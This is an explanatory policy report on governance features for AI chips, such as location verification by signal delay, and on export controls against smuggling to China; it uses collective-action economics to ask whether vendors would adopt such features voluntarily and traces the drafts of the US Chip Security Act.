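# Why AI chip vendors may not add governance features alone, and whether one rule should bind them all

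## AI chips, export rules and governance features

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. A governance feature is hardware, firmware or software on such a chip that lets the chip's maker, its owner or a government check or limit where the chip runs or what it does. Some of these features already exist, partly because data-centre operators want them for security, while others are only designs. The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a check against smuggling on advanced AI chips sold abroad. Much of the dispute over the bill is commercial, about whether any chip company would add such a check by itself and whether foreign buyers would go elsewhere if every American company had to.

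### Vendors and buyers

Nvidia, AMD and Intel design AI chips and sell them to outside customers. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and have recently begun selling them to others. Huawei, in China, designs the Ascend series. Few of these vendors manufacture the chips they sell. TSMC makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Huawei is the exception because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, forcing it to build a separate manufacturing chain.

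The market is very concentrated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares what the five largest vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

| Vendor | Main AI chips | Computing power shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | TPU | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | Instinct | 226,000 | 5.0% |
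| Amazon | Trainium and Inferentia | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | Ascend | 132,000 | 2.9% |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. To convert another chip, analysts divide its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. This compares specifications on paper, and Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* database uses the same unit, warns that real performance can differ. Most of the database's estimates also have a range of about a factor of two. The rough scale is still clear, with the four American companies in the table accounting for about 97% of its computing power.

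Nvidia's lead looks larger in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻*, an August 2026 article by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, which put Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market at about 90% and described Intel's success so far as limited. The gap between 90% and 65% probably comes from what each figure counts. Google has kept most of its chips for itself, so they add to the world's computing power without appearing as sales. Nvidia's chips are also expensive, at around $30,000 for a high-end one. But Google is growing fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the combined computing power of the previous quarter's shipments, according to You in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

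Most of these chips stay in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which draws on customs records, reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including what China makes for itself. The remaining 18% or so went to other countries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power.

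Foreign sales are still worth a lot of money. Nvidia made $17 billion of sales in China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, or 13% of its total, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Some other foreign buyers are neoclouds, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. One of them, the Singaporean company Megaspeed, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

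### Export controls and diversion

The US Commerce Department writes and enforces chip export rules through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Since October 2022 those rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, using performance thresholds that define which chips count as advanced. The department tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then loosened them later that year. Since December 2025 the US has allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to China, though Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered the mainland.

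Diversion means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. Usually a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, relabels them and ships them to China, Grunewald told the AI news publication Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). The shell company then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) also found signs of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China through purchases by universities.

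Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total had reached 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate draws on two methods. The first adds up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the sum for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each seemed to handle. The two results overlap, which is somewhat reassuring, but the first depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling comes to light, and the researchers considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

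Part of the difficulty is that export rules depend on information regulators do not have. A licence specifies where a chip may go, but as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the controls themselves give officials no way to confirm who has a chip after the sale or detect its passage through a third country. In-person inspections are slow and can be inconclusive. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, at the US government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the company's chips. Nvidia later said that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

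### What governance features can do

Researchers also call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. Depending on the feature, an outsider may be able to identify a chip, verify its location, record its use or disable it.

The most basic governance feature reports a chip's identity, and it is already in commercial use. It relies on remote attestation, in which a chip gives a distant computer cryptographic proof of its identity and state, such as which firmware it is running. When the chip receives a message, it uses a secret key stored inside it to compute a signature, a string of digits that only a holder of that key could have produced for that message. The distant computer checks the signature with a matching public key, without receiving the secret one. Modern data-centre GPUs can do this. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that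 Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in its processors.

Location verification, which is already partly in use, adds a measurement to that proof. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google tracks the location of AI chips across its own data centres for security purposes. Nvidia has its own tracking software, and engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Making location verification a general condition of export remains a proposal.

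Recording use in a form that a regulator could rely on is further off. The H100 already contains counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power draw, but their designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence against an owner with something to hide. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness, places tamper-resistant meters among those that still need research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then four more years before enough chips carried them. Cloud companies log chip-hours and power for billing, but those records are kept outside the chip, and each company's cover only its own customers.

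Disabling a chip is the most intrusive power, and for AI chips it exists mainly in proposals. A kill switch would let someone turn a chip off remotely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, so it stops by default when nobody renews the licence. One of Petrie's designs combines this with metering. Thousands of security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would count down a usage allowance. According to Ansari, 10,000 such blocks would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. In 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, proposed preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters reported would be technically more complex than checking their location.

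A chip can prove its identity and rough location without giving outsiders a way to shut it down. Neither function requires a backdoor, a hidden way into a device that its owner does not control. Transformer likewise notes that neither the delay-based check nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor. Public debate often conflates these powers, so suspicion of one spreads to the others.

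### How location verification works

GPS is poorly suited to locating these chips because its signals are too weak to pass through data centre walls. The leading alternative measures how long a message takes to travel. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Malaysia, and there is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, in Kuala Lumpur.

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
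2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip.

Since the number is new each time, a valid signature shows that the holder of the key answered after the question went out. The clock then puts a limit on how far away the answer came from. No signal travels faster than light, and this one had to go out and come back, so the one-way journey took at most half of the measured time:

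distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a server receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip must be within 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2, or 1,000 km, of the server, dividing by 2 because the signal travels both ways.

The chip is probably much closer than the limit. It needs time to compute the signature, network equipment adds delays and cables seldom run straight, but the formula assumes the whole delay is straight-line travel. Each millisecond of delay, whatever its cause, adds 100 km to the limit. Because part of the route may not be fibre, a cautious verifier might also use the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the limit for the same reply to 1,500 km.

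That can be precise enough for export control. The nearest point of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a signed reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the mainland under either assumption. It does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within range. A 20-millisecond reply, with a limit of 2,000 km in fibre, would leave it largely unclear whether the chip is in mainland China.

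Using more servers narrows down the chip's possible location, since the chip must lie inside every circle at once. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that worldwide coverage would take 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location. This may reassure a buyer worried about surveillance, since the check reveals neither an address nor the data that the chip is processing.

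A fast, correctly signed reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is not far away, provided that its key has stayed secret and the server is trustworthy. A slow reply, or none, is much weaker evidence. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that many data centres sit behind firewalls or have no outside connection, and that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that does not reply may only be switched off. The paper also reports that some critics doubt such checks would hold up against a determined state.

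Fist said that BIS currently "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips have gone overseas. He argued that location checks would separate the exported chips that smugglers very probably have not touched from those that deserve an investigation, and inspectors could start with the second group.

Knowing a chip's location also reveals little about its use. In an example from CSIS, a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its replies to a location check would look the same in either case. The chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from data centres in Southeast Asia would have passed such a check. Such rentals were generally legal at the time if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China.

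## Why a vendor might not act alone, and what a common rule would change

Even with these limits, location checks could reduce smuggling. That might benefit every American chip vendor, because the government would have less reason to close foreign markets to them. But only the vendors that add the feature pay for it. In a collective-action problem like this, everyone would gain if all acted, yet each does better by leaving the action to others. The economist Mancur Olson analysed such problems in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). One of his examples was firms in a competitive market. They all want a high price, but each also wants to sell more, and the extra output drives the price down. Olson concluded that a large group will rarely secure a shared benefit unless somebody compels its members to contribute or rewards only those who do.

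### The argument applied to AI chips

Applied to AI chips, the argument has five premises. Policy researchers have stated some of them separately. This report reconstructs the rest, and the reasoning that connects all five, from Olson's theory.

1. When one vendor adds a governance feature, all American vendors benefit, including those that do not add it.
2. The vendor that adds the feature pays for it and loses sales to buyers who distrust it.
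3. Some of those sales go to American rivals whose chips lack the feature.
4. A vendor acting alone therefore loses more than it gains.
5. If all the vendors acted together, each would gain more than it lost.

If the first four premises hold, no vendor will add governance features alone. If the fifth also holds, all vendors could be better off under a uniform mandate, which is a binding rule that puts the same duty on every vendor it covers.

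The shared benefit is access to foreign markets. Export rules apply to every vendor's advanced chips, so when officials respond to smuggling by restricting another country, all vendors lose sales there. Rampant smuggling could lead BIS to extend its ban to important re-export countries, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the think tank CNAS. By January 2025, the US had already extended some form of restriction on AI chip exports to all but 18 countries, an expansion that Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, attributes partly to evidence of smuggling. The government withdrew the January 2025 rule four months later (Gomes, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026).

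The size of this benefit depends on what officials would otherwise do. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted toward prioritising US chip firms' market share. A vendor that expects the government to keep markets open anyway has little to gain from adding features to prevent a ban.

The costs fall more clearly on a single company. CSIS lists compliance procedures, audits and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams, and sees no "clear commercial upside" to offset them. Export law adds another disincentive. CNAS explains that criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and that officials also consider wilfulness when setting civil penalties. A company that has made the required checks therefore has a reason to learn as little as possible about who ends up with its chips. This implies that a vendor with a location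 check would take on a legal risk that its less informed rivals avoid, though CNAS does not draw this conclusion.

The premise that buyers would move to an American rival without the feature has less support. CSIS and Transformer both describe a risk that buyers will leave for foreign suppliers. That some would choose another American company instead is an inference, though a plausible one, since a buyer who wanted an Nvidia chip would probably find AMD's closer to it than Huawei's. The case for a mandate depends on this premise, because a US rule can stop American vendors from taking one another's suspicious customers but cannot stop a foreign vendor from taking them.

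Gomes reaches a related position without going through these steps. He considers adoption, rather than technical feasibility, the main limit on governance through hardware, and he leaves open whether chip companies will cooperate voluntarily or wait for a law. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) were more hopeful in 2024. They urged chip designers to take the initiative, beginning with the chips at highest risk of diversion, and argued that this could support trade by reducing the need for country-wide bans. If the five premises are right, the researchers were asking a vendor to accept a loss that would benefit its competitors.

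Olson was most confident in predicting inaction in large groups, where one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the others. He thought the outcome could go either way in a group of a few companies, where each can see what the others do and may bargain or retaliate. Only a handful of American companies sell AI chips, so the size of the group is not enough reason to expect inaction. Whether to expect it depends on how the sales a company would lose by adding the features alone compare with what open markets are worth to it.

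### Engineering cost and buyer suspicion

A governance feature can cost a vendor money in two ways. The vendor has to build and run it, and may lose buyers who fear that it lets the vendor or the US government watch or disable their chips. For location verification, the cost of building and running the feature is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue.

CSIS estimates that the firmware update would cost under $1 million. By the upper estimate, 500 landmark servers would cost $12.5 million a year, so the first-year total would be at most $13.5 million. Nvidia's Chinese sales figures imply that its total revenue was about $130 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so the whole scheme would have cost about 0.01% of revenue. Selling 450 fewer high-end chips at $30,000 each would reduce Nvidia's revenue by the same $13.5 million.

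Other estimates are lower. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that urged designers to act, estimated that setting up the entire scheme and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. It assumed several dozen servers at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. The 2025 estimate assumes more servers and a much higher annual cost for each. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a common version of the method that uses only a dozen or more servers. Vendors might not need to buy any, since the engineers who demonstrated the method on H100s used Google's cloud service, according to Transformer. James Petrie, who once worked on firmware at Intel, did not expect the update to be much work, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reported. The estimates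 differ more than tenfold, but even the highest is negligible for Nvidia.

Features that need new hardware could cost more. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at over $500 million on a 5-nanometre manufacturing process and possibly over $700 million at 3 nanometres, and major design changes usually take two to three years. If a governance feature added 10% to a $700 million design, the extra $70 million would be only about 0.05% of Nvidia's revenue. Extra components could cost far more because the vendor pays for them on every chip. O'Gara and colleagues think it plausible that such features would not raise the price of a leading chip by a large percentage, but even 1% of Nvidia's revenue in that fiscal year would be $1.3 billion. Burga considers a blanket requirement reasonable for delay-based location checks, which use functions already in the chips, but warns that it could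 backfire for features that are not yet commercially viable.

Any serious commercial objection to location verification must therefore rest on lost sales. CSIS says that Nvidia, AMD and Intel are concerned mainly about strategic risk in markets that care about sovereignty and neutral supply chains, rather than technical cost. If even slight suspicion among buyers reduced Nvidia's revenue by 1%, the company would lose nearly 100 times the highest estimate of what location checks would cost in their first year. But buyers may not leave, and if some do, a vendor may be able to replace them. CNAS observed in 2025 that US demand for Nvidia's chips was strong enough for the company to redirect sales from risky foreign buyers to domestic ones. As long as a vendor can sell every chip it can get made, it loses little money when a suspicious buyer leaves.

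### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two equal American vendors, A and B, each earn 100. Adding a governance feature costs 2. A vendor that adds it alone loses 15 in sales, 10 to the other vendor and 5 to non-US makers. Each vendor that adds the feature helps keep foreign markets open, which is worth 8 to A and 8 to B. If both add it, neither can win over the other's buyers who distrust the feature, so each loses only the 5 to non-US makers.

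| | B does not adopt | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not adopt** | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 118, B earns 91 |
| **A adopts** | A earns 91, B earns 118 | A earns 109, B earns 109 |

If only A adopts, it earns 100 − 2 − 15 + 8 = 91, while B earns 100 + 10 + 8 = 118. If both adopt, each earns 100 − 2 − 5 + 16 = 109.

Whatever B does, A earns 9 more by leaving the feature out. It gets 100 instead of 91 if B has not adopted the feature, and 118 instead of 109 if B has. B faces the same choice, so neither adopts and each earns 100. If a rule required both to include the feature, each would earn 109. Even if only A adopted, their combined earnings would rise from 200 to 209, but A would lose 9 while B gained 18.

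In this example, buyers' suspicion deters A more than the engineering cost does. Even if the feature were free, A would earn only 93 by adopting alone, so it would not adopt. If buyers had no objection to the feature, A would earn 106 and would adopt without a rule. With these numbers, a vendor would adopt alone if it expected to lose less than 6 in sales. The example also exaggerates the engineering cost, which at 2% of earnings is nearly 200 times the highest estimate for location checks as a share of Nvidia's revenue.

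The case for a rule depends on how many sales the vendors would lose to non-US makers. Before those losses, each vendor would earn 100 − 2 + 16 = 114 under the rule. If each loses 14, it earns 100, the same as with no rule. If each loses more than 14, both are worse off than with no rule.

The example's figure of 5 may be too low, because a rule changes the choices of suspicious buyers. When A adopted alone, 10 of the 15 it lost went to B because B still sold a chip without the feature. Under a rule, no American vendor would sell one, so those buyers would have to accept the feature or go abroad. The result of 109 holds only if they all accept it. If they all went abroad, each vendor would lose 15 to non-US makers and earn 99. The break-even point of 14 is reached if nine-tenths of them leave. Much of the dispute over substitution (buyers switching from chips that a rule covers to chips it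 doesn't) concerns what this group would do.

The case for a rule also depends on the value of open markets. If each adopter's contribution were worth 3 to each vendor instead of 8, both would earn only 99 under a rule, even with just 5 going abroad. A vendor could therefore doubt the case for a mandate because it thinks the government is unlikely to close more markets, even if it doesn't expect many buyers to switch to Huawei.

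For any number of equal vendors, *n*, two conditions must hold for the argument to work:

b < c + r + f

n × b > c + F

Here *b* is what one vendor's adoption is worth to each vendor, and *c* is the cost of the feature. A lone adopter loses *r* in sales to American rivals and *f* to non-US makers. When all vendors adopt, each loses *F* to non-US makers. The first condition means that no vendor adopts the feature alone, and the second means that every vendor gains if all adopt it. Both hold in the example, where 8 is less than 17 and 16 is more than 7.

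### When vendors might act without a mandate

A small change to the example can make a mandate unnecessary. Suppose each vendor gains a benefit worth 20, but only if both adopt the feature. This could happen if officials would keep a country open only once they could check every AI chip there, since smugglers could otherwise switch brands. A lone adopter would now earn 83 and its rival 110. If both adopted, each would earn 113, and neither would have a financial reason to drop the feature, because its earnings would fall to 110.

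The vendors still have to reach joint adoption. While neither has adopted, each earns 100 and would drop to 83 by going first. Adopting first is the better bet only if a vendor is more than 85% sure that the other will follow. An agreed technical standard might provide that confidence. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, work with chip companies and international standards bodies to harmonise security features. Gomes argues that chip companies would prefer one international standard to several sets of compliance rules. The agreement in the example could still break down if joint adoption drove more than 8 per vendor to non-US makers, instead of the assumed 5, because each vendor would then do better by dropping out.

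CNAS considers it likely that nearly all smuggled AI chips are Nvidia's. If so, Nvidia could bring about most of the reduction in smuggling without waiting for AMD, at least until smugglers turned to other brands.

A government can also reward the vendors that adopt. Olson called this kind of reward a selective incentive because only contributors receive it. In the original example, any reward worth more than 9 would make adoption the better choice whatever the rival did. Burga proposes market access as the reward. Under the tiered export rules of January 2025, a company in a partially restricted country could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. His plan would have cut that limit to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, but kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security features. A vendor with certified chips could then have sold each buyer in those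 countries up to 1,500 more a year without a licence than an uncertified rival could, worth about $37.5 million at the price Burga uses. He expected this to start a "race to the top" among vendors.

Burga's precedent comes from data exports. In 2016 BIS exempted sensitive data from its normal restrictions if companies encrypted it to a strict standard, and the major American cloud companies now advertise that they comply. This shows that a condition for export can become a selling point, but encryption protects the customer's data, whereas a location check mainly serves the exporter and the regulator, so buyers might value it less. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, Aarne, Fist and Withers suggest a different incentive, an advance market commitment, which is a promise to buy a product that meets a set specification, made before anyone has developed it.

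Olson's other exception is a group with one large member. If that member's share of the benefit is enough to justify paying the whole cost, it may act even if the others contribute nothing. Olson called such a group privileged and noted that its smaller members tend to take advantage of the large one.

To see how this might apply to chips, suppose A has 90% of sales and earns 180, while B earns 20. In the original example, putting the feature on every chip was worth 16% of earnings to each vendor, and putting it on half was worth 8%. At the same rate, A could cover 90% of chips alone and gain 14.4% of its earnings, or about 26. After paying 2 for the feature, A would come out ahead if it lost less than about 24 in sales. That limit is 13% of its earnings, compared with 6% for each of the two equal vendors.

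If acting lost A sales at the original rate of 15%, A would lose 27, so it would still decline to act. But B would have to almost double in size to take 18 of that. If B could supply only 5 more, A would lose 14 (5 to B and 9 abroad) and end up with about 190. B would gain customers and more open markets without paying anything.

Nvidia may be in this position, given its dominant share of sales. CNAS would like designers to agree on a common protocol, but notes that "as a start, NVIDIA could implement these measures alone." This is a judgement about practicality and does not show that Nvidia would profit. Nvidia's existing tracking software is opt-in, as PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported, so a smuggler could decline to sign up.

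The exception also weakens the collective-action argument. If a vendor with 90% of the market refuses to act, fear of its small American rivals is unlikely to be the main reason. It may expect to lose many sales abroad, or it may see little value in preventing new export bans. A mandate would solve neither problem. The argument applies better to a market with several strong American vendors. The AI chip market may be becoming more like that as Google sells more of its chips to outside customers.

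### What large vendors could gain from a rule

A uniform mandate would protect a large vendor from losing suspicious buyers to another American company, because every American competitor would have to add the same feature. If a worried customer asked why the vendor had added it, a salesperson could also say that the law requires it.

A common rule would not reassure buyers who are worried about the US government, and it might worry them more. Companies can have valid commercial reasons to verify location, according to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, but a mandate would look like deeper US government control over American AI technology. The Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in backdoor, had government backing but appeared in only one commercial phone, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip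 Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The comparison is imperfect because delay-based location checks need no backdoor. Still, if the law creates suspicion, a mandate will send more sales abroad than one vendor acting voluntarily would.

Easier market access could be worth more. AI Frontiers suggests that location checks might ease American concerns about smuggling and so help vendors sell to "swing states", countries on good terms with both the US and China. Large vendors would be well placed to benefit because they have the most chips to sell. But vendors would gain this access only if officials responded by approving more exports. A law that only required the feature would impose the cost on vendors without guaranteeing those approvals.

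A mandate might also weaken smaller competitors. Salop and Scheffman, in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), showed that a company can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its rivals' costs by more. The rivals then charge more or produce less, and the company can raise its price or take some of their customers. Regulation can have this effect when compliance has a large fixed cost, because a small company has fewer sales to spread it over.

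Suppose that a third vendor, earning 10, joins the two that earn 100. The feature still costs it 2, since writing and testing firmware takes about as much work for a few thousand chips as for a million. That is 20% of the small vendor's earnings, compared with 2% of a large one's. If the other effects keep their original proportions, each vendor gains 16% from open markets and loses 5% to non-US makers. Under the rule, the large vendors would rise from 100 to 109, while the small one would fall from 10 to 9.1. Any vendor earning less than about 18 would lose from the rule.

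The burden would depend on the feature. If a start-up with revenue of $100 million had to build its own server network, the most expensive version of location verification would take 13.5% of its revenue, compared with 0.01% of Nvidia's. Under the 2024 IAPS estimate, the start-up would spend less than 1%. Hardware requirements could create a bigger gap. According to IAPS, Nvidia's and AMD's chips already contain security modules that could probably support location checks after a firmware update, whereas a newcomer without such a module would have to design one. Gomes warns that one vendor's proprietary governance features could entrench the dominant companies. He proposes open standards for how chips prove their state and for the systems that check them, while letting each company protect its own engineering.

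Large vendors could gain only so much this way. A US mandate would not raise costs for Huawei or any other maker outside its reach, and the small American vendors it would burden have few sales to lose. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for example by keeping out new competitors. If large chip vendors expected such an advantage, they would have reason to lobby for a mandate, but the industry's main trade groups have opposed one. That opposition is evidence against a mandate clearly benefiting large vendors, though they may be misjudging their interests.

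Congress could exempt small vendors to spare them the fixed cost. Stigler's work suggests that this would have political appeal. He noted that US oil import quotas gave the smallest refiners the most generous allowances for their size. But an exemption would reopen the gap that the mandate closed, because suspicious buyers and smugglers could again get an American chip without the feature. If the vendor earning 10 were exempt and took just 5 in sales from each of the large vendors, they would each fall from 109 to 104 while its own sales doubled. It might then try to stay small enough to keep the exemption, or a larger company might sell chips through a small affiliate.

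Vendors could avoid this problem by sharing the fixed cost. CNAS points out that, with a common protocol, the same landmark servers could check chips from different companies, and vendors could pay for them in proportion to their sales. If the feature cost each vendor 2% of its earnings instead of a fixed 2, the small vendor would pay 0.2 and earn 10.9 under the rule, the same 9% gain as its larger rivals.

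## The Chip Security Act and the case its supporters make

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal for a common rule in the United States. It would order the Commerce Department to require a check against diversion on advanced data-centre AI chips sold abroad, whichever American company designed them. Congress had not passed it as of 6 December 2026. Successive drafts have given the department more freedom to decide what counts as a check, and its decisions would affect how equally the rule treats competing vendors.

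### How the bill changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced its companion, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). A draft substitute for the House bill, dated 15 July 2025, loosened several requirements, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a third version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the committee's version, and Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes its main deadlines.

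| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips covered** | Advanced chips, and computers containing them, under listed export codes | The same, but Commerce may limit the list to products marketed for AI data centres | Advanced AI chips under export controls |
| **Who must act** | Not specified for the check; licence holders must report diversion | The same, but companies that only manufacture chips are exempt | Exporters; others in the supply chain must give Commerce information on request |
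| **Checks that count** | Location verification fitted to the product | Location verification by inspection, company certification, signals from the chip or another method | Inspections, company attestations, signals from the chip or another method |
| **Deadline for the first checks** | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| **Left to Commerce** | Which techniques are feasible, and which further mechanisms to add later | Also whether to waive the requirements | Which check applies, and whether to require stronger ones later |

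The May 2025 bill would have required vendors to sell chips "outfitted with" a mechanism that verified their location, so the check had to be part of the product. The July draft changed this to "secured by", which allows checks that don't modify the chip, such as an inspector counting servers. That draft still required some form of location verification. The committee's version does not, but it requires the mechanism to provide reliable evidence of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

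Huizenga filed a fourth version on 28 June 2026 as a proposed addition to the House's annual defence bill. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. It lists four kinds of acceptable check:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
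- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

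The attestations in the second item are statements by companies, unlike remote attestation, in which the chip itself supplies the proof. An American company giving one must show that it has continuous, secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This would be much harder for a vendor that sells chips outright and then has little contact with them than for a large cloud company running its own data centre abroad.

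Because any one of the four can be enough, Commerce could carry out the Act without requiring a governance feature on any chip. The Act would then rely mainly on inspections, and Rehman, who supports the bill but has no legal training, worries that "periodic" visits would be too predictable. She argues that owners with advance warning could move incriminating items before the inspectors arrived. If chips had been smuggled, though, they would usually be missing, and the owner would have to borrow others to fill the gap. Counting the chips would not reveal the substitutes, but checking each chip's identity against export records could. The June text allows unannounced visits but does not require them.

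In two places, the June text requires less of Commerce than the March passages Rehman quotes. The committee wanted Commerce to require checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text says "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that Commerce itself will send to Congress. The committee also required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, whereas under the June text the rule "may" include that duty.

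The reporting duty matters commercially because a company can currently lower its legal risk by not looking into where its chips end up. No exporter would gain that advantage if all of them had to run a check and report failures, but the advantage may remain if Commerce leaves the duty out of its rule.

### Deadlines and costs

If the Act became law at the end of December 2026 in its June form, Commerce would have to give Congress its recommended checks by late July 2027 and proposed regulations by late September. The final rule and the first checks would be due at the end of 2027. Under the original 180-day deadline, location verification would have been mandatory by the end of June 2027.

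The first checks must use techniques that are feasible when the Act passes, which favours inspections and delay-based location checks over designs that still need years of research. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, then up to two more years to require them, so those might not arrive until the end of 2030. The May 2025 bill and the July 2025 draft obliged the department to require any additional mechanism it judged appropriate, but the two 2026 versions only permit it to do so. Rehman thinks the timetable is far too slow, though she notes that the deadlines are upper limits and wants Commerce to move faster.

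The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million in total between 2026 and 2031. It also expects the Act's private-sector mandate to cost companies less than $214 million a year, the threshold above which federal law treats such a mandate as expensive. But this second estimate leaves out most of what vendors would pay, so it does not show that the checks would be cheap for them.

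The omission follows from how the office defines a mandate. No company has a right to an export licence for an advanced AI chip, so a new condition for getting one does not count as a mandate. The office counted only the requirement that companies without a licence answer Commerce's requests for information, and it expected them to have that information already. Think tanks' estimates are therefore better evidence on the cost of location checks.

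### The clause on kill switches

The July 2025 draft added a clause, kept in the June 2026 text, that rules out reading the Act as an order to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause also covers location checks that require physical changes to hardware and mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

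This clause is weaker than a ban, because Congress is not directing Commerce to require a kill switch but does not plainly forbid the department from choosing to. Commerce would find it difficult to require one in the first stage, because the mechanisms have to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and disabling the chip would not verify anything. It has more room in the second stage, when it may study any method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use and may require enhanced mechanisms that it judges appropriate. A foreign buyer worried about American control would have more reason to trust a clause that barred Commerce from requiring a kill switch.

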